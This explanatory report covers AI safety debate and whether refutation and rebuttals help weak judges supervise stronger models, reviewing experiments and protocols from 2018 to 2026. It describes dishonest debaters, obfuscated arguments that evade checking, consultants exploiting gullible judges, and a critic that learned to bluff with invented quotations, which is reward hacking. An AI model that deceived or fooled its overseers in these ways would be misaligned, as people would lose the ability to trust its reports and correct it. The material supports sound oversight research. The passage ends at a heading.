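# Do judges use rebuttals? Refutation as a mechanism in AI debate

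## How a judged debate works and what counts as a rebuttal

AI safety debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue over the answer to a question. A judge, either a person or another model, reads the argument and decides which side is right. The judge usually knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Researchers have since built many versions of it, and they disagree about whether refutation helps the judge reach the right answer. Some of that disagreement comes from inconsistent terminology, since one experiment that removes "the rebuttals" takes out material that another keeps under a different name.

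Judged debate differs from the discussion groups in *SLMJury* (2026), where three models criticise one another's verdicts and decide the outcome themselves by consensus or majority vote.

### Why a judge might need help

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kinds of output they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, training produces answers that sound true whether or not they are.

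Checking a model's work can be hard even when the model isn't superhuman. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, give ordinary examples: checking a graduate-level physics solution takes a physicist, checking a literature review takes time, and finding certain timing bugs in code takes very careful reading. Model judges have this difficulty too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural for developers to use one generation of model to grade the next, in which case the grader soon falls behind the system it grades. Debate gives such a judge a second expert with a reason to look for the first one's mistakes.

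### One debate, from question to verdict

In an invented example, a judge who is slow at arithmetic has to decide how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. Debater A must defend the answer 83 and Debater B the answer 67.

A and B each write an opening speech without seeing the other's. A writes that fifty of the numbers are divisible by 2 and thirty-three by 3, which makes 83. B writes that fifty are even and that the odd multiples of 3 add only seventeen more, which makes 67. B then adds, "Anyone who gets 83 has counted the multiples of 6 twice." B knows only which answer A has to defend. B's added sentence is a *pre-emptive refutation*, an attack on the opposing answer by a debater who has not yet seen the opponent's argument.

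Each debater then reads the other's opening and writes a second speech. B points out that A's two lists share 16 numbers (6, 12, 18 and so on), so the answer is 83 minus 16, or 67. A replies that the question says "or", so a number on either list counts. Both speeches are *rebuttals* because each responds to something the opponent said, even though A's doesn't answer B's objection. The judge reads all four speeches, confirms that 6 is on both lists, and votes for 67.

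A *critique* is a critic's first statement about an answer it has read. Suppose that, this time, nobody assigns sides. A solves the problem and submits 83 with its working, and B reads the submission and comments that A counted the multiples of 6 twice. B's comment is a critique. If A replies, that reply is a rebuttal, and so is anything B writes after that.

B has now made the same point three times under three names, each time having read a different amount beforehand. *Refutation* is the general word for all three. If an experimenter deletes the rebuttals, the judge still has the refutation that matters, which is B's correct guess at A's mistake in the two-sided version and B's critique in the second version.

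Debaters in actual experiments do refute in advance. Arnesen and colleagues instructed their models to attack the opponent's position from the first speech on. In one of their debates, about a man on his way to see his girlfriend, an untrained model had to argue that he meant to ask her to live with him for a while. It spent most of its opening arguing that he could not have meant marriage, because the girlfriend was a stickler for punctuality and so was not ready to marry. The argument is very weak, but it is plainly aimed at the other side's answer.

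### The formats

In a *simultaneous* debate, both sides write each round at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. In a *sequential* debate, the second speaker also sees what the first has just written. The number of rounds therefore doesn't determine the number of rebuttals. A one-round simultaneous debate contains none, while a one-round sequential debate can contain one, since the second speaker can answer the first.

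The second speaker in a sequential debate also gets the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose simultaneous speeches for this reason, citing earlier evidence that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Speaking order may not always matter, though. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried both simultaneous and sequential speeches and found no significant difference in how often judges were right. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by alternating speeches.

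Debates also differ in who picks the sides. Most experimenters *assign* them, so one debater always defends the wrong answer and the other always defends the right one against attack. With *chosen* sides, a debater defends the answer it would have given anyway. In the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues (2024), one debater chooses its side and the other must take the opposite one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes its own answer and a critic chooses whether to agree with it. A response that agrees still counts as a critique in this report, even though it doesn't refute anything.

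*Consultancy* is the usual comparison. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst case of RLHF. The judge talks to a single expert, who argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one the other half. The consultant may have to answer the judge's questions but never an opponent's arguments. Arnesen and colleagues dropped the questions and ran three versions:

- In *single consultancy* the judge reads one case for one answer.
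- In *ensembled consultancy* the judge scores a case for each answer separately, and the experimenters combine the scores. This helps to cancel a judge's habit of believing whoever happens to be speaking.
- In *double consultancy* the judge reads both cases side by side. Neither consultant has seen the other's.

Arnesen and colleagues instructed their consultants, like their debaters, to criticise the rival answer. Double consultancy can therefore contain plenty of pre-emptive refutation, and to the judge it looks exactly like one round of simultaneous debate. They describe the gap between debate and double consultancy as a measure of how much refutation matters, but it measures the effect of rebuttal rather than of all refutation. Even that measure is rough, because the consultants had also trained for a different game from the debaters. Elasky and colleagues use "double consultancy" for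 a different setup, in which two consultants each write and defend their own answer and may well agree.

In an *openings-only debate*, the experimenters cut every rebuttal from the transcript before the judge reads it. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the judge sees only the proposer's answer and the critic's first stance on it. Cutting a finished transcript is a cleaner test than holding a shorter debate, because debaters who know they have only one speech may write it differently.

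| What the judge reads | Pre-emptive refutation | Critique | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single or ensembled consultancy | Possible | No | No |
| Double consultancy | Possible, from both sides | No | No |
| Simultaneous debate, first round only | Possible, from both sides | No | No |
| Simultaneous debate, two or more rounds | Possible, from both sides | No | From the second round |
| Sequential debate with two sides | Possible, from the first speaker | No | From the second speech |
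| Proposer's answer and critic's opening only | No | Yes | No |
| Proposer's answer, critique and replies | No | Yes | Yes |

For the last two rows, Kenton and colleagues (2026) write *A* for a solution alone, *AB* for a solution and a critique, and *ABA* for a solution, a critique, and the solver's reply.

### What the judge can see for itself

In the *hidden-text setting*, the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. Experimenters usually use QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and mostly its science-fiction stories. The judge sees the question, two possible answers, and whatever the debaters choose to quote. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a debater could quote at most 250 characters per speech, so a full round revealed no more than about 1.8% of an average story. In 91% of cases, judges had between 45% and 55% confidence in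 either answer before the debate began, so they were guessing, and almost any quotation gave them new information.

This makes later speeches hard to interpret. One of the sample debates from Arnesen and colleagues is about whether a family is travelling together through space as missionaries who want to colonise planets or to make money. In the second speech for the money side, the debater accuses the opponent of misreading a quotation, then produces a new quotation in which the grandfather grumbles about the quality of their vehicle. If a judge changes sides after that speech, the cause could be the rebuttal or the new quotation, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone.

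In the *visible-answer setting*, the judge has the whole problem and the proposed answer. Elasky and colleagues use programming problems and abstract grid puzzles, and Kenton and colleagues (2026) use competition-style mathematics. As in the counting problem, the judge could in principle work everything out alone. A debater can only help the judge check the answer, by pointing to the numbers counted twice or to an input on which a program fails.

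The experiment by Carro and colleagues falls between the two. It hides no text, but it concerns little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, and its human judges are not experts. Debaters can bring in facts that the judge doesn't know, and they have no story to quote as proof.

### Scoring the verdicts

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right. It is a good measure when the judge picks between two answers that are equally likely to be correct, since guessing then scores 50%. When the judge accepts or rejects a single answer and most answers are good, accuracy is a poor measure because accepting every answer would score well.

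Suppose a judge reviews 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. The correct answers it accepts are true positives (TP), and those it rejects are false negatives (FN). The wrong answers it rejects are true negatives (TN), and those it accepts are false positives (FP).

*Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the judge's scores on correct answers and on wrong answers. The score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) for correct answers and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) for wrong ones. The twenty wrong answers therefore count as much in total as the eighty correct ones.

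The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) uses all four counts at once:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct.

| Judge | TP | FN | TN | FP | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 0.44 | 0* |
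| Tosses a coin | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.51 |

*The formula gives zero divided by zero here, which by convention counts as 0.

The judge who accepts everything and the judge who checks have the same accuracy but different macro-F1 and MCC scores. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges more likely to agree with the proposer, which can raise their accuracy when most proposals are right. Kenton and colleagues (2026) chose the MCC to track a judge through training. They treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking, where a model learns to win the judge's approval without getting better at the task.

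### Being moved and deciding better

Rebuttals can change a judge's verdicts without making them more accurate overall. Suppose a judge decides 100 debates, once without the rebuttals and once with them. If the rebuttals turn ten wrong verdicts right and ten right verdicts wrong, twenty verdicts change but accuracy stays the same. The share of changed verdicts, or flip rate, measures the rebuttals' *influence*, while measuring their *benefit* requires comparing the verdicts with the true answers. Equal accuracy with and without rebuttals is therefore weak evidence that judges ignored them.

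Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured persuasiveness and judge accuracy separately. They made their models more persuasive mainly by generating several speeches and keeping the one that a stand-in model for the judge scored highest. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. More persuasive consultants also won more often, but their judges became less accurate.

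Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's verdict before and after a debate, which measures the effect of the whole debate but doesn't isolate the effect of rebuttals. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The experimenters also gave Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false general belief about each topic before it judged. With the true belief, its accuracy rose over the debate from 91.4% to 93.4%; with the false one, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Averaging the two conditions hides these opposite shifts, leaving a statistically insignificant decline from 52.3% to 50.8%.

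A critic that cheats can also influence a judge without helping it. Kenton and colleagues (2026) weakened one of their judges by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic trained against that judge learned to bluff, including by inventing quotations from the solution under review, and easily swayed the judge.

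## The view that refutation is what makes debate work

The case for debate rests on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) treats this as a claim to test, since it may hold in some settings and fail in others. For it to help a weak judge, the opponent must be able to find the flaw in a false answer, and the judge must be able to recognise the flaw once the opponent points it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone.

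*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example from computer code. A program is supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". The check looks reasonable, but a model trained as a critic objected that a user could get round it with a similarly named folder. Once the objection has been made, the flaw is easy to see, because "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir".

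### One path through the argument

Irving and colleagues explain the method with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the fast passport service takes only two weeks. All the possible points, replies and replies to replies form an enormous tree, and the debate follows only one path through it.

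That path is informative because each debater picks the branch that best supports its case. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so when the passport objection fails, her other objections probably fail too. An amateur can judge a game of Go between two professionals for the same reason. The amateur can't tell whether an opening move was good, but can count the score at the end. For this to work, debaters must stick to their line of argument. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she loses because she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

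Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, gives a more exact version. The judge becomes a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and answers yes or no. "Fast" means that H's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of q.

- With no debaters, the judge computes H(q). It can settle the problems in the class P, those that a fast algorithm solves unaided.
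- With one debater, the answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that Alice can find some statement x that makes the judge accept. This gives NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them.
- With two debaters, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Alice must find a statement x that the judge still accepts after every possible reply y from Bob.
- If the debaters keep alternating for a number of rounds that grows with the question, the formula becomes ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). This gives PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

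Theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. The whole gain comes from "for every y", which is the opponent's chance to refute. Without Bob, only Alice's "there exists" remains, and the judge again checks only one-sided cases. Bob chooses y after reading x, so y corresponds to a critique and Alice's next move to a rebuttal. The formula can't represent a pre-emptive refutation, because Bob would have to choose y before knowing x.

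The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### Narrowing a false result to one step

A long calculation shows how refutation can make up for a judge's weakness. The calculation starts with 1 and, at each of 1,024 steps, triples the number and keeps only the last three digits. The judge can triple a number but can't do it 1,024 times. The correct final result is 481. Alice says it is 004, because at step 694 she wrote 396 instead of 369 and carried the mistake forward.

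In each round, Alice states the value halfway through the disputed stretch, and Bob accepts or rejects it. The mistake must come later if he accepts the value, and at that point or earlier if he rejects it.

| Round | Step Alice reports | Her value | Bob's reply | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 441 | Accepts | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | 524 | Rejects | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | 801 | Accepts | 641–768 |
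| 4 | 704 | 404 | Rejects | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | 641 | Accepts | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | 161 | Accepts | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | 564 | Rejects | 689–696 |
| 8 | 692 | 041 | Accepts | 693–696 |
| 9 | 694 | 396 | Rejects | 693–694 |
| 10 | 693 | 123 | Accepts | 694 |

The judge now only has to check whether three times 123 is 396. The product is 369, so Alice loses. Ten rounds are enough because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, and a calculation of about a million steps would need only twenty.

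Alice can't avoid being caught by lying about the midpoints. Whatever value she gives, one half of the stretch still begins with a number both sides accept and ends with one Bob disputes. If Alice had been right and Bob had been lying, the step he ended up attacking would have been correct.

### How the judge should score refutations

The argument fails if the judge ignores the exchange. A judge who looks only at the two answers, 004 and 481, has no reason to prefer either. Alice then does as well by lying as by telling the truth, and Bob gains nothing by learning to find her mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues' doubts about how much refutation contributes are therefore a challenge to the theory as well as to one experiment.

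The judge also has to do more than check step 694. It never confirmed that the value at step 512 was 441, but accepted it because Bob didn't dispute it. Once it finds a false step, it must count that against Alice's final answer rather than dismiss it as a slip. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing", which leaves both decisions to the judge.

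The obvious judging policy, voting for whichever answer now seems more likely, can fail to reward refutation. If both debaters are still poor at arguing, Alice's mistake is only weak evidence that Bob is right, so an honest judge may not reward Bob for catching it. Late in training, if the first speaker nearly always tells the truth, the judge learns to believe that speaker and discount the challenger, so an occasional lie goes unpunished.

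School debating has a stricter convention, under which the judge accepts every claim that the other side leaves unanswered and rejects every claim that the other side refutes, unless someone refutes the refutation. This rewards debaters for exposing errors, but it also lets the last speaker win automatically, because nobody can answer the final speech. A debater can also make more claims than the opponent has time to address. Irving and colleagues avoid that second problem by letting a debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. They recognise that judges may resist this rule when the surviving point is more emotionally convincing. The rule also works badly when a conclusion rests on, say, twenty weak pieces of evidence, because losing one should hardly matter. They therefore propose that debaters state their confidence in each point and that opponents attack only overconfidence.

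Under another possible rule, the first debater to say something demonstrably false loses. The safest strategy is then to say nothing that anyone can check. Alice would announce "004" and refuse to give any midpoints.

A better rule makes what the judge infers from silence depend on how many rounds remain. If nobody challenges a claim when five rounds remain, the judge treats it as a claim that its author could have defended for five rounds. If someone does challenge it, the rest of the debate is about that claim, and whoever wins that dispute wins the debate. When no rounds remain, the judge infers nothing from silence, so the last speaker cannot win simply by making a claim that nobody has time to challenge. This rule suits the halving example, but only with capable debaters, since early in training an opponent may stay silent because it missed the error. How much a judge should infer when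 a claim survives a given number of rounds is still an open question.

Debates between people have exposed further loopholes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes human debaters arguing about physics problems before human judges. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the organisers made both sides list their claims and objections, and chose one objection as the subject of the next round. Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later picked whichever meaning suited them. The remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy, which has no record of what was said afterwards.

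### Evidence that critics find what people miss

Experiments on critiques test part of the theory directly by measuring whether people notice more errors once a model has pointed to them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid labellers to list as many flaws as they could in short summaries of stories and articles. The labellers worked either alone or with up to eight critiques by a model. In some summaries, the writer had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

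Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The people who wrote the misleading summaries then checked all the labellers' criticisms, and judged 73% of the unaided ones and 71% of the aided ones valid. So the critiques helped labellers find the flaw more often without a noticeably higher rate of false alarms.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and this gap showed no clear sign of closing in larger models. A debater with this weakness could detect that its opponent was wrong but be unable to show the judge why.

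McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code and trained a critic called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the experimenters knew which errors a critic should find. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least one time in three. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

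The same team ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human had already rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by that much only 6% of the time. The difference overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

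CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Versions that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, the reviews caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented ones. An invented bug is a false refutation, which the other side could answer in a full debate. Neither experiment allowed a reply, and both measured the flaws in the reviews rather than the accuracy of a final verdict. The experiments support the claim that a critique can expose errors, but they don't show whether rebuttals add anything.

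Critics have since taken on much harder work, and they still accept flawed solutions and reject sound ones. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that attempts open problems in mathematics, with a critic that must approve each solution. The critic helped stop wrong solutions on almost every problem. On one problem, a critic that had followed the earlier attempts accepted incomplete solutions at seven points, while a critic with no memory of those attempts rejected all seven. On another, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its cited sources didn't prove. On a third, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although human referees considered it correct apart from minor revisions.

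False objections matter more when the original answer is good. In *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse scientific data, adding a critic at the end of one model's work improved its weak answers but made its stronger ones worse.

Training can improve error detection. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for accurate critiques of its own reasoning detected 57.3% of wrong steps, up from 31.6%, with GPT-5-mini as the grader. But models can still notice a mistake without reporting it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that when mistakes were inserted into models' written reasoning, the models often still reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistakes. That is useful for solving problems, but a debater that behaves this way gives the judge no refutation to read.

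### The image experiment

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier that never saw a whole picture, identified the digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels from it. In the debate, an honest player named the true digit and a liar named a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, three each, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher.

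The honest player won 88.9% of these debates, even though the experimenters gave the liar the win if any of the nine false digits worked. With four pixels, the judge was 48.2% accurate on random pixels and 85.2% accurate with debate. These results depended on making the liar commit to a digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, because the liar could adapt its lie as the game went on.

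The experiment shows that an honest opponent can get a weak judge to the right answer, but it provides little evidence about refutation itself. The judge had been trained on random pixels and saw only which pixels the players had revealed, not who revealed them or in what order, so it could not treat any pixel as a reply to another. The experiment also compared debate with random pixels but not with pixels chosen by a single adviser.

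A 2026 re-examination added that comparison. It used three sets of images, each in two versions, and revealed four of the 36 cells in each picture. In consultancy, one agent named the image's category and chose all four cells. With a judge trained only on random cells, the consultant named the right category less often as the researchers let it search harder for persuasive cells, with drops of 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Debate's accuracy stayed fairly steady, and with the search at full strength, debate beat consultancy on all six versions.

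However, debate added little to what the judge could have supplied alone. At best, it was 2.9 points more accurate than averaging the judge's opinion over random selections of cells. The opponent mainly stopped the other agent from exploiting the judge's blind spots.

The researchers then trained judges on the debates and told them what each side was claiming. Debate no longer meaningfully beat consultancy. On handwritten digits, the best debate version reached 94.1% and consultancy 94.4%. Scrambling the record of who had revealed each cell also hardly changed the results, so these judges were not relying much on the exchange between the two sides. They were tiny networks that looked at cells rather than reading arguments, and a language model might use an exchange that they could not. Still, the results show that an opponent can improve the outcome by limiting how much the other side can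 mislead the judge, even when the judge doesn't follow who answered whom.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the halving example, Bob could calculate every midpoint himself. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which nobody can check every step this way. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

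Suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice argues that it is prime, claiming that it has no factors below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to locate a factor to say which, and that is far harder than running the test. If he guesses and the debate moves to a smaller range, Alice can split that range again and leave him with the same problem.

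Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a good judge, because Bob could explain that testing a number is easier than factoring it. The physics debates worried them more. A dishonest debater there could choose a supporting claim that was about 50% likely to be true, argue that it implied the false answer, and defend the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the error could be almost anywhere.

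They could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments looked much the same because they were also long and depended on many steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step in an honest argument to side with the honest debater. One side says the argument is probably sound, the other says it contains a mistake somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is right. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hopes for debate had been "overly optimistic".

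One response is to require the debaters to write out a complete argument that a person could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates with this requirement in which the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the requirement may be impossible to meet because the version of the argument a human can follow may have far too many steps to write down, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

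### Replacing the refutation with a probability

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims to examine next and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

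Leaving aside a scaling factor that makes later rounds count for more, Alice's reward in each round is

a × (v − p)

Here p is Bob's probability for the claim under discussion. Alice sets a to 1 if she thinks p is too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. In the last round, v is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws answers to the smaller claims at random from Bob's probabilities, and v records whether those answers support the larger claim. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

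Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If a person can judge the next claim, Alice's best plan might be to pick one and say that 90% is too low. She has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Bob has defeated the argument by doubting each claim, without identifying the false one.

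Bob could then defeat an honest prover's sound argument by doubting every part of it. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for *stable* arguments, in which small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part of a stable argument has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number. For example, a claim that most studies support a drug is stable when two-thirds of them do, because a few bad studies wouldn't change the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 for this claim. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct is much less stable, with a ρ of 100. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong each time, then each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the chain always fails.

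Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover who knows the answers to the smaller claims and has a stable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that for any particular dishonest prover, some estimator can win on average without needing vastly more computation, even if the prover's argument is unstable. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims per round, so that number has to stay low. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint by changing the definition of stability.

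The protocol keeps the idea that debaters shouldn't gain by lying, but it gives up much of the original account of debate, in which the judge sees the flaw. It also rejects true conclusions when the only available arguments for them are unstable. The proof that a good estimator exists doesn't show that training will produce one.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator to debate reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. They used Llama models with one to eight billion parameters as the debaters, and stronger models gave the final verdicts in place of a human. They trained the estimator to make its probabilities match those verdicts and rewarded the prover for exposing errors in the probabilities.

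Neither the prover nor the estimator learned its role. In the runs with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and did not improve, while the prover barely changed from its starting behaviour and usually earned negative rewards. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims strayed from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage. The theorem's assumptions did not hold, because the estimator was badly calibrated, the arguments were incoherent and the final verdicts were noisy.

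Guan and Hou argue that these failures reflect a mismatch between the game's incentives and how such models learn, and that scale alone would not fix them. Their experiment can't establish that, because the models were very small by 2026 standards. Training the largest for 120 rounds took four days on their hardware. They also kept the debates short and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so they never tested the situation the protocol was designed for.

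## The view that judges gain from seeing both sides, not from rebuttals

Adding an opponent to a consultancy lets the judge hear a case for the other answer and lets each speaker respond to the other. When judges do better in debate than in consultancy, either change could be the reason. Someone choosing between a flat and a house learns something from hearing one agent praise the flat and another praise the house, even if neither agent mentions the other's property.

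Arnesen et al. tried to separate the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttals. They concluded that hearing both sides accounted for most of the benefit in their experiment, and they found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdict. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. (2024) had already found that extra rounds of debate did not make model judges more accurate. All three experiments date from 2024 and used models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. Newer models may argue and judge differently.

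### How the experiment worked

Arnesen and colleagues used 433 of the harder questions in QuALITY, after removing questions that overlapped with their training transcripts. One debater defended the right answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that annotators had marked as most tempting. The judge couldn't see the story, but software showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Each debate had two rounds, and the debaters gave their speeches simultaneously in each round. The judge read all four speeches, named a winner, and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%.

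The experimenters trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on 1,611 transcripts of earlier debates and consultancies with human verdicts. They did this because the original model agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. The judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments had sided with its strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by a co-author of the new experiment, called that earlier judge "way too exploitable". If a judge agrees with almost any consultant, consultancy looks bad, and debate looks good by comparison whether or not rebuttals work.

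The debaters were copies of a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. They first learned to imitate speeches by human debaters and by GPT-4-Turbo, and then practised against themselves. In each practice debate, one side wrote two openings and then two second speeches for each opening, which gave the judge four debates to score. Each second speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that side, and each opening's score was the average of that confidence over the two debates that began with it.

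For two speeches with scores r₀ and r₁, the training target was to prefer the first with probability

σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and γ was 7 for debate. Suppose the judge ends up 80% and 60% confident in the two debates that share one opening, and 50% and 30% confident in the two that share the other. The openings score 0.70 and 0.40, so the model learns to prefer the better one with probability σ(2.1), or about 89%. The two second speeches that follow the better opening score 0.80 and 0.60, which gives σ(1.4), or about 80%.

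Although the score didn't depend on which answer was correct, it rewarded any rebuttal that raised the judge's confidence, so the debaters had a reason to learn to refute as long as the judge responded to rebuttals. The practice debates also included pairs that differed only in one side's second speech. Comparing the judge's confidence within those pairs would show how much the second speech changed it, but not whether a rebuttal or a new quotation caused the change.

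Debaters won more often after training. Against an average opponent from different stages of training, the starting version won 31% of the time and the final version won 67%. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between copies of the final version. Consultants became more convincing too, but the judge did not become more accurate when judging them.

### From 68% to 77%

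The experimenters compared debate with single consultancy, adapted from Michael and colleagues, and with two stronger versions of their own, ensembled and double consultancy. The accuracies below are averages over the models at different stages of training.

| Format | Judge accuracy | Gain over the row above | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | – | The judge reads one case for one answer |
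| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 4 points | The experimenters combine the judge's scores for two separate cases |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 3 points | The judge reads the two cases together |
| Debate | 77% | 2 points | Each speaker reads the other's opening, and the models have trained by debating |

Combining scores helps because it cancels out a judge's general trust in consultants, even though the judge is as gullible as before. Suppose a judge gives the consultant for the right answer a 70% chance of being correct and the consultant for the wrong answer 60%. In single consultancy, the judge believes whichever consultant it hears, so it is right half the time. But the second score also implies a 40% chance for the right answer, and averaging 70% with 40% gives 55%, so the judge picks the right answer. Combining scores also helps a judge that is usually unsure but occasionally sees a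 quotation that settles the matter, because it has two chances to see one.

Double consultancy uses the same kind of one-sided speeches but lets the judge compare them directly, so the judge can do some of the refuting itself. It may notice that one case quotes the hero's own explanation while the other quotes a rumour, or that a passage in one case undermines the other, even though neither consultant knew what the other would quote.

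In the three consultancy formats, no speaker reads an opponent's argument. Seven of the nine points gained between single consultancy and debate therefore appear without rebuttals, so rebuttals could explain at most the other two. Arnesen and colleagues suggested that this two-point gain may have been small because the debaters weren't refuting each other in any meaningful way, or because the judge didn't benefit from reading their refutations.

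The last step compares rebuttals with a different kind of second speech, since consultants also spoke twice. They were instructed to use new material, but 98% of what the fully trained consultant quoted in its second speech repeated quotations from its first. So the rebuttals were compared with a fairly weak alternative, and debate still scored only two points higher.

The debate models were also trained differently from the consultants, so better openings could account for some or all of the two points. A further test by the experimenters makes this explanation quite plausible.

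### Debates with one speech each

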